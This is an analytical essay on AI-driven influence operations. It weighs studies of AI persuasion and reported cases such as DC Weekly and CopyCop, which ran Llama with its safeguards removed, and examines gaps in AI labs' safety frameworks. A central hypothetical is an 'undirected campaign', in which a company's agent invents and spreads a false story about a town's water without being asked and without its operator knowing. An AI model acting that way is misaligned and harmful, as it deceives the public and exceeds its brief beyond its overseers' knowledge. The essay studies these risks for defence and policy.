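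An undirected campaign would also require different defences. OpenAI separates safeguards against a malicious user from safeguards against a misaligned model, which causes the harm by itself. To stop a malicious user, a company can train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for misuse and restrict who gets access. Refusals would not stop an undirected campaign, because nobody makes a harmful request. The company would instead need evidence that the model cannot carry out such tasks alone, that it reliably follows instructions and avoids harm, that overseers would catch it, or that it has no channel through which to act. The last is the simplest for the filter company, because an agent that can draft posts but not publish them can't run a campaign.

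### Would there be a threshold at all?

Human involvement might also shrink so gradually that no campaign is clearly the first autonomous one. The man in Eastmere might check every post this year, one in 20 next year and one in 100 the year after, and then start skipping days. Each step would look much like the last, and historians would struggle to say when he stopped directing the campaign.

Many operators will also want to keep some control. *Channeling Augustus* argues that the United States should use AI agents in influence operations abroad. Its author, Yayboke, is a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and an executive at the AI company FilterLabs.AI. Yayboke thinks that choosing the audience and the moment matters as much as the content, and would have agents find and monitor sources and suggest when and where to post. But people would validate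 the sources and keep "multiple points of control". Yayboke's reasons are ethical, but a less scrupulous government might keep people involved because a badly timed lie could embarrass it. The Iranian exile group whose agent held live conversations still had a committee to approve content.

If operators prefer supervision, fully autonomous campaigns may remain rare long after they become possible. This is a good reason not to treat the removal of the last person as a turning point in labour or cost, and the breakfast calculation supports the same conclusion.

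Some changes are more abrupt, however. An operator who wants agents to argue individually with thousands of residents, for example, has to give up approving each reply in one step. The same is true of frequent changes in tactics. If a manager approves one change a day, a campaign can change course 30 times in a month. If software reviews the campaign every ten minutes, it can change course up to 4,320 times, which is too often for one manager to approve each change.

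Having an operator who rarely intervenes is also very different from having none, because even a lazy operator can stop a campaign that goes wrong. The man in Eastmere might switch his agent off if residents began threatening staff at the waterworks. In the undirected case, the filter company doesn't know there is a campaign to stop. This difference depends on who knows about the campaign, and it would be just as large if the agent were no more capable than last year's.

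### What if attention is the real limit?

The argument for a jump holds only if a shortage of labour has been the main thing limiting campaigns, not just one of several. If most propaganda fails because nobody cares about it, software that makes more of it will mostly produce more propaganda that fails.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from Graphika, the company where Nimmo devised his scale. Its report *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reviewed nine operations, including Russian, Chinese and pro-Indian campaigns. AI had helped them produce more content faster, but the quality remained low and the content drew limited engagement from real users. The faults included poor grammar, presenters whose lips didn't match their words, and instructions to the AI that operators had accidentally left in published articles. Graphika sells intelligence about online threats, so it had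 little commercial reason to play them down.

Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels, shows why volume can be a misleading measure of engagement. By 2023 it had made more than 4,500 videos promoting China, which combined AI voiceovers and stock footage. The channels had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found no organic engagement. Some videos had no comments, and the comments on others probably came from fake accounts.

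These operations come close to a natural test of the argument, because AI had already removed much of the labour of writing and making videos. If that labour had been the main limit, their reach should have grown with their output. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy conclude that earlier expectations of sophisticated, convincing AI campaigns were largely overstated. IntelEye's poor results in 2026 suggest that handing the posting to AI as well doesn't solve the problem. The doubt has persisted as models have improved. Writing in October 2026, DiResta accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but regards their influence on public opinion as an open question.

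Attention also limits how much the swarm can adapt through its millions of experiments. To detect a difference between a version of a post that gets a reaction from 1% of viewers and one that gets 1.5%, an agent would need about 7,700 views of each version by the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power). A million such tests would require around 15 billion views. Shadow Play's total views would have been enough for fewer than 8,000 tests, even if every viewer had been real. An agent could learn faster from large differences or from written replies, but it would still need people to see its posts.

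*Cheap Tricks* has two weaknesses as evidence about autonomous campaigns. It covers operations that researchers had found, and clumsy ones are easier to find. It also dates from November 2025, before most of the agent-run campaigns, and describes operators who used AI to produce material in bulk. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a sophisticated campaign of the kind that GoLaxy's leaked documents describe. A system that adapted to its audience's responses might do better than one that only published more, but nobody has tested this on a real platform.

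Supporters of the argument can also reply that a campaign doesn't need to persuade a mass audience. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Russian operations now aim to change what people talk about and rarely try to change what they believe. Researchers at Clemson University traced invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media to Google searches. If Eastmere spends the last week before the vote arguing about solvent, the man has achieved something even if most residents think the story is nonsense. But he has had to get their attention, so the limit still applies, even with a lower standard for success.

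A stronger reply is that campaigns can now reach people through chatbots. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* reports that 42% of American adults use chatbots to search for information. In an investigation by Chinese state television, researchers posted many fake reviews of a nonexistent fitness tracker online, and within hours chatbots were recommending it. Chatbots seem to be most vulnerable on subjects with little reliable information. Two weeks before the Texas Senate election, a fake video linked to Russia accused the candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the video's false claims.

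A campaign like this needs no followers, because readers come to the chatbot for an answer and it supplies one. Volume may matter more here than on social media, and automation provides volume. This is the most plausible way that removing human labour could greatly increase reach. But the campaign depends on the chatbot's mistake, which a person with a few cheap tools can exploit about as well as an autonomous agent can.

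The objection about attention is the strongest of these objections to the claim that influence operations would suddenly achieve far more. The evidence supports the first two premises reasonably well: the need for human labor limited production, and software can now replace much of that labor. It doesn't yet support the premise that larger and faster campaigns will be much more effective.

### Would it cross a laboratory's threshold?

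Several AI companies publish frameworks that set out which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Most of these frameworks have no threshold for undirected disinformation campaigns, which suggests that most of the companies don't regard such a campaign as a jump in capability.

OpenAI used to have a threshold for persuasion. thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the highest level from the 2023 version, which a model would reach if its content could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their interests. That standard is very demanding, and it measures how persuasive the content is. An agent that invented a mediocre rumour and spread it for a month without being asked would therefore have fallen far short of it.

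In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks. Its 2025 framework covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI said persuasion did not fit. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Disinformation would probably not meet several of these criteria. Large campaigns are not new, since the Internet Research Agency ran them without AI. The harm can also often be remedied. A town can usually correct a rumour about its water, for example, though perhaps not before an election.

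OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal in particular. thezvi accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society but argued that this didn't excuse OpenAI from tracking it. A company can't fix the public's trust in what it reads, but it is the only party that can test an unreleased model. However, the old threshold didn't measure autonomy, so keeping it would not have helped much with undirected campaigns.

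The same framework has a research category that sounds much more relevant, Long-range Autonomy, which covers a model's ability to carry out a long sequence of actions "without being directed by a human". But the actions must be enough to cause one of the severe harms that OpenAI tracks, such as a major cyberattack, and influence operations are not on that list. An undirected campaign would still matter to OpenAI. Before it releases a model with dangerous capabilities, the company may need to argue that the model shows minimal signs of deception or scheming, and such a campaign would badly weaken that argument.

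In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk and names influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets three tiers of capability for cyberattacks but none for harmful manipulation, for which it describes OpenAI's approach as "exploratory". It suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

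Its section on loss of control also leaves a gap. OpenAI includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, but spreading a false story about a town's water is none of these. The campaign could still count as loss of control if the company were unable to direct the model or shut it down. But the filter company could shut its agent down at any moment, and hasn't only because it doesn't know that it should.

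The top cyber tier shows what a threshold for delegated campaigns might look like. A model reaches it if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high-level desired goal". OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, applied a standard of this kind when it announced that the Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

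A company could replace "attack" with "influence operation" in that sentence, but it would have more trouble measuring the result. In a hacking test, the model either gets into the system or doesn't, but a disinformation test needs an audience, and companies can't ethically use the public. Schroeder and colleagues want developers to submit their models to standard persuasion "stress-tests", which would at least make it possible to compare models. Those tests would measure how well a model persuades when told to, so developers would still need a separate test for whether it starts deceiving people unasked.

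Google DeepMind has gone further than OpenAI on manipulation. In September 2025 it added a critical level to its Frontier Safety Framework for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm. The level again concerns how powerful the manipulation is, and it mainly addresses misuse. A successful delegated campaign on a national scale might reach it, but the scare in Eastmere would not.

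Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but set no threshold because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. The policy has changed since, so this may not reflect the company's current rules.

European law has a similar gap. According to Mako, the EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative techniques but does not treat coordinated activity by agents as a separate category.

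OpenAI may change its position. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching thresholds largely drawn up in 2023. For now, a company would be more likely to learn of an undirected campaign from an incident report than from a capability test. OpenAI says it learns of incidents through user complaints, staff alerts and press reports, among other sources. In Eastmere, the company would have to wait until someone at the water utility questioned where the forged laboratory report came from.

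## Which findings of the GPT-3 studies still hold?

OpenAI's framework uses what people could do with the tools of 2021 as the baseline for deciding whether a risk is new. CSET published its tests of GPT-3 that year, so they are a good record of that baseline for disinformation. Models have improved greatly since then, but several of the 2021 findings concern readers and social media accounts, which a better model doesn't automatically change.

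### Credible text in bulk

CSET found that GPT-3 could write large numbers of credible short messages. The finding still holds as a minimum for current models, which write such messages at least as well. They can also sustain longer texts, in which GPT-3 tended to lose focus.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested this skill with honest texts. People read six social media posts asking for charitable donations, some of them written by GPT-4.5, and could give away part of a $0.10 bonus. GPT-4.5's posts did better than those by the human writers, who had academic training in behavioural science in one experiment and were ordinary Americans with a financial incentive in the other.

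The quantity of disinformation has grown too. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that the Internet Research Agency, at its height, published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week with a team of 400. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* reports that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites that relies on AI, published more than 19,000 articles a month, or about 4,400 a week. The comparison is rough, because the agency's staff also made memes and ran false personas, while CopyCop mostly rewrites other people's news.

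### Persuasion

The finding that GPT-3's text could shift opinions also still holds. It is harder to say how much more persuasive models have become, because the GPT-3 studies tested static messages, while the largest recent experiments test conversations.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group.

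Some participants instead read a 200-word model-written message. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, a difference of about three points with each model. These figures imply that the static messages moved opinion by about seven points and the conversations by about ten. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller project, reported that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

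In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a real election. The conversations shifted preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026), in *The Persuasion Machine*, put the effect at several times that of traditional political advertising. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. However, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and the targets of a covert campaign would not.

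These figures shouldn't be compared directly with GPT-3's. Goldstein and colleagues reported a 19-percentage-point rise in the share of people who agreed with a claim, while the 2025 experiment in Science measured people's average position on a scale. If everyone in Eastmere moved from 45 to 55 on a 100-point scale of support for removing the mayor, the average would rise by 10 points, but the share in favour would rise from 0% to 100%.

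In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), talking to a chatbot raised the share of people who supported giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video in which a person argued for the policy. But the video lasted at most a minute and a typical chatbot wrote 614 words, so the chatbot had room for more arguments.

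*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes the most demanding comparison with people, using nearly 19,000 conversations. Models out-persuaded random members of the public by 8.2 points on a 100-point scale, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, elite debaters by 4.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. The debaters included four world champions and had chosen the issues. Even with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were 4.1 points behind.

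The models won mainly by writing more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model replied almost instantly with 294. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

This limits what a covert campaign can gain. An agent posing as a mother of two in Eastmere can't answer a neighbour with 294 words in under a second without raising suspicion. It would have to write as briefly and slowly as a person, which would make it about as persuasive as a very good debater. Such an agent could still have a lot of influence on a town forum, especially if it held a thousand conversations at once.

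The effects also fade. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. An agent that argued with Eastmere's voters in the last few weeks before the election might keep a good part of its effect until polling day, but one that did so the previous winter would have to persuade them again.

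There is less evidence of progress since GPT-3 in static messages. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found in three experiments with 4,829 people that such messages change attitudes. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence that models and people differ overall in persuasiveness. Even in conversation, larger models are only modestly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated that using ten times as much computing in training adds about 1.6 points. GPT-3's results are therefore a lower bound for models that can argue back, and perhaps a fair estimate for those that only post.

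### What did the human editor contribute?

In the GPT-3 studies people often chose which outputs to use, and that choice could make a large difference to the results. Suppose one output in five is good. An operator who posts a random output without reading it will post a good one 20% of the time. An editor who reads ten and picks the best will find a good one with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89,

or 89% of the time, provided that the outputs are independent and the editor recognises a good one. A study that tested only the editor's choices would make the model look more than four times as reliable as it was.

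The editor matters much less when the model is better:

| Share of outputs that are good, and so success without an editor | Success when an editor chooses from ten | Editor's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 69 percentage points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50 percentage points |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 10 percentage points |

In the experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, GPT-3's articles needed little human screening for relevance, since about nine in ten made the intended point. Removing the rest raised readers' agreement with that point by only about two percentage points, while choosing the most persuasive articles added about six.

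Editors also cost money. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser calculated when a human-machine team is cheaper than people writing everything themselves:

(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*

Here *w* is the hourly wage, *L* is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, *α* is how many times faster a person can review a post than write one, *IC* is the cost of generating a post, and *p* is the share of outputs that are usable. Musser's average costs, based mostly on Russian operations, were 44 cents for a human-written post and about one cent for a generated one. If people review five times as fast as they write, each generated post costs 9.8 cents to produce and review, and nearly all of that goes to the reviewer. At *p* = 0.25, a usable post costs 39 cents, 5 cents less than a human-written one. At *p* = 0.9, it costs 11 cents.

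As the model improves, the human reviewer finds less to reject but still accounts for about nine-tenths of the remaining cost. An operator would therefore have a strong incentive to use another model as the reviewer.

### Can a model do the selecting?

Part of the editor's job was to discard text that missed the point, because GPT-3 often failed to produce the disinformation that researchers requested. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to argue for conspiracy theories and used another model to check whether they tried. Ordinary GPT-4o tried to in 97% of conversations, while the newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused. An operator who uses a compliant model now has little off-message text to discard, and a model can do the checking.

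People also picked the most persuasive text, a task that Hackenburg and colleagues automated in 2025. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. At each turn, this model chose from at least 12 candidate replies. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open-weight Llama models, but only about 0.6 points to that of leading commercial models. The researchers suggest that the commercial models gained less because their replies were more consistent.

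This is good evidence that a model can select persuasive text. But the selector had learned from the reactions of thousands of paid participants, data that few operators could easily collect. It also chose slightly less accurate replies from the Llama models, though lower accuracy would matter little to a propagandist.

A selector doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose it accepts 80% of good posts and 20% of bad ones. From 100 posts, of which 20 are good, it would pass 16 good posts and 16 bad ones. Half of the posts the operator published would then be good, up from a fifth, without anyone reading them.

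A human editor is therefore largely no longer needed to keep text on message, and is needed less for choosing between replies. None of these experiments, however, tests whether a model can choose between false stories, for example by judging whether Eastmere residents are more likely to believe a story about leaking solvent or one about a hidden laboratory test.

### A Russian site that switched to AI

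DC Weekly, a Russian propaganda site that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists, began using generative AI in September 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, PNAS Nexus, 2025) is a rare study of a real operation before and after such a change, based on 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied articles almost word for word, largely from The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. After that, it used a model to rewrite stories with a particular slant, mainly from Fox News and Russian state media.

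After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. This comparison leaves out the two months before the switch, when the site had slowed down, because including them would have exaggerated the increase. The researchers acknowledge that other things may have changed at the same time.

**Range** also seems to have widened, though one of the measures is weaker than it looks. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article concerned each of 28 topics, and then calculated its entropy:

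H = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the article on topic *i*. An article on a single topic scores zero, and one that covers several topics scores higher. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this measures how mixed each article was, not how much the articles differed, so a site with one article on guns, one on Ukraine and one on tennis would score zero.

The change in sources is better evidence. Once a model could add the slant, the site could use mainstream reports that lacked it. Articles also mentioned guns and crime more often, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

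DC Weekly's articles were about as persuasive after the site began using AI as before. Researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' main points. The AI-assisted articles did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible. Since DC Weekly had copied the earlier articles from other outlets, the study in effect compared the AI-assisted articles with the work of those outlets' writers.

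The model was apparently GPT-3. An article published on the first day of the switch carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Models' statements about their own version are sometimes wrong, so it may have been a close successor. Either way, these results are a field test of roughly the technology that CSET studied, and are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

DC Weekly also used AI to help choose its material. Notes left in its articles show that a model scored source articles for importance, giving 75 to a Fox News report about alleged abuses at the US tax agency. The researchers couldn't tell whether the site chose articles by score alone or a person made the choice with the scores as a guide. But anyone reading the finished articles would surely have deleted the notes, so the site seems to have published at least some articles unread.

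The site's most successful lie was that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. The study describes AI rewriting and scoring news but not inventing this story, which suggests that people invented it. The rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look genuine.

### Who can get a model?

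In 2021 OpenAI controlled who could use GPT-3, and CSET's researchers needed its permission. Restricting access no longer works as a general defence, because nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it.

The CopyCop network is an example of the change. The Alliance for Securing Democracy describes strong technical links between it and DC Weekly. Recorded Future concludes in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow, very likely operates the network's sites with support from Russian military intelligence. Dougan has denied that an earlier group of sites belonged to a Russian influence operation (Recorded Future, 2024).

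DC Weekly had used OpenAI's technology. By 2025, according to Recorded Future, CopyCop was very likely running versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 with the safeguards removed, on its own servers. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the servers.

Removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop's sites kept publishing the model's mistakes after the change. In February 2025 one site ran an article that included the model's disclaimer that it could not visit websites and that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Dougan complained at a Moscow event that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news.

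Musser expected restrictions to become less useful. In the cost analysis, monitoring a company's model adds little cost for propagandists who can switch to an open-weight one. The persuasion experiments support this, because a small Llama model with an automatic selector was at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Persuasive propaganda doesn't require the newest model, though GPT-5.2's refusals suggest that a company can still keep its newest models from some operators.

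### Should defenders still target accounts?

CSET's advice to target fake accounts and other infrastructure instead of authorship still holds, and the case for it is stronger than in 2021. So many honest people now write with AI that machine authorship is poor evidence of deception. Labelling messages as AI-generated may not help much either, since Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that earlier research did not find that such labels made messages less persuasive.

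Investigators can still detect disinformation operators through their infrastructure. Recorded Future linked CopyCop's sites through shared servers and web addresses registered in batches, and concluded that a group of 35 American-themed sites almost certainly shared one server. Meta reports that detection based on behaviour also still works on social media.

But operators can replace the accounts and sites they lose. CopyCop set up more than 300 sites in the first months of 2025 and used some of them to host copies of others so that its material would survive a takedown. An agent that could open accounts or build sites by itself would make replacement even easier. Defenders who follow CSET's advice will know where to look, but they may not be able to keep up.

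Text can still provide useful clues. The notes that DC Weekly's model left behind helped researchers date the switch to AI. But such clues depend on carelessness, and a better model or a simple automatic check would remove most of them.

### Would people believe a story that a machine invented?

CSET could not say how potential followers would respond to a conspiracy theory that GPT-3 had devised. More than five years later, this is the 2021 study's most important untested question.

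Costello and colleagues asked nearly 4,000 Americans to each describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. Ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive.

When the version without safeguards argued for the theories, more than a quarter of its checkable claims were false. In one conversation, ordinary GPT-4o fabricated evidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and the participant's confidence in the theory rose from 49% to 99%.

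It is less clear how much the fabrication helped. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the average increase in belief to 4.6 points. But in the 2025 experiment on political issues, telling a Llama model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. The results probably differ because most policies have respectable arguments on both sides, so a model can argue for either side without lying, while a false conspiracy theory has much less true evidence behind it.

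These results suggest that a language model can strengthen a story people already half believe. But the participants supplied the theories themselves, and people have to notice a new story before they can argue about it. The story about solvent in Eastmere's reservoir would start with no believers. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) studied newer theories about a recent assassination attempt, but people had come up with these too, and the model argued against them.

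For a conspiracy theory to spread, people also have to pass it on, not just believe it. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts. The model's arguments for a conspiracy had little effect on what they wrote, while its arguments against one had a large effect. If this holds outside the experiment, a model could persuade many people of a false story without getting them to pass it on.

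The CSET researchers' guess that producing many narratives would improve the odds of one going viral also remains untested. If each story had a one in 1,000 chance of going viral, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent stories did. If each had a one in a million chance, the figure would be 0.1%. Nobody knows which is closer to the real odds, and stories from the same accounts would hardly be independent.

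Researchers could probably now test safely whether people believe stories invented by a model. After the conversations, Costello and colleagues had a model correct the false claims it had made, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Researchers could therefore show volunteers stories about a fictional town, some invented by people and some by a model, and correct the stories afterwards. This would show which stories people believe but not which ones spread, because the researchers could hardly let the volunteers pass them on.

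### What would each kind of campaign change?

A well-documented campaign on a real platform would affect the old findings differently depending on whether a person had ordered it:

| Finding from the GPT-3 studies | After a delegated campaign | After an undirected campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Models can write credible text in bulk | Intact | Intact |
| Their text can change opinions | Intact | Intact |
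| People need to select the output | Obsolete | Obsolete |
| No autonomous system could replace the whole Internet Research Agency | Obsolete only if the agents matched the agency's range of work | Probably intact, since one company's agent could run a small campaign |
| Defenders should target fake accounts | Intact | Weaker |
| Nobody knows how audiences respond to a machine's own story | Partly answered, if the agent invented the story and outsiders repeated it | Partly answered, on the same conditions |

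If a delegated campaign ran well after a single instruction, it would mainly overturn the studies' conclusions about staffing. CSET expected managers to keep choosing among a machine's outputs, and such a campaign would show that this job was unnecessary. The measurements of persuasion would still hold, because readers respond to the post, not to how many people approved it. The agent would also still need accounts, so platforms could still look for them.

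An **undirected campaign** would not change those measurements either, but it would undermine the assumption in all the studies that somebody wanted the text, even if only a researcher. Musser's equation describes a propagandist deciding whether AI is worth the money, and nobody makes that decision in an undirected campaign. Restricting access would not help, because the water filter company is a legitimate customer with an honest purpose.

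The advice about accounts would also be somewhat less useful. The filter company's agent might post from the company's own accounts, which belong to a real business and have years of ordinary history, so a platform looking for false identities might find nothing wrong. Someone would have to check the claim about the water against the utility's test results, which takes longer than spotting a fake account.
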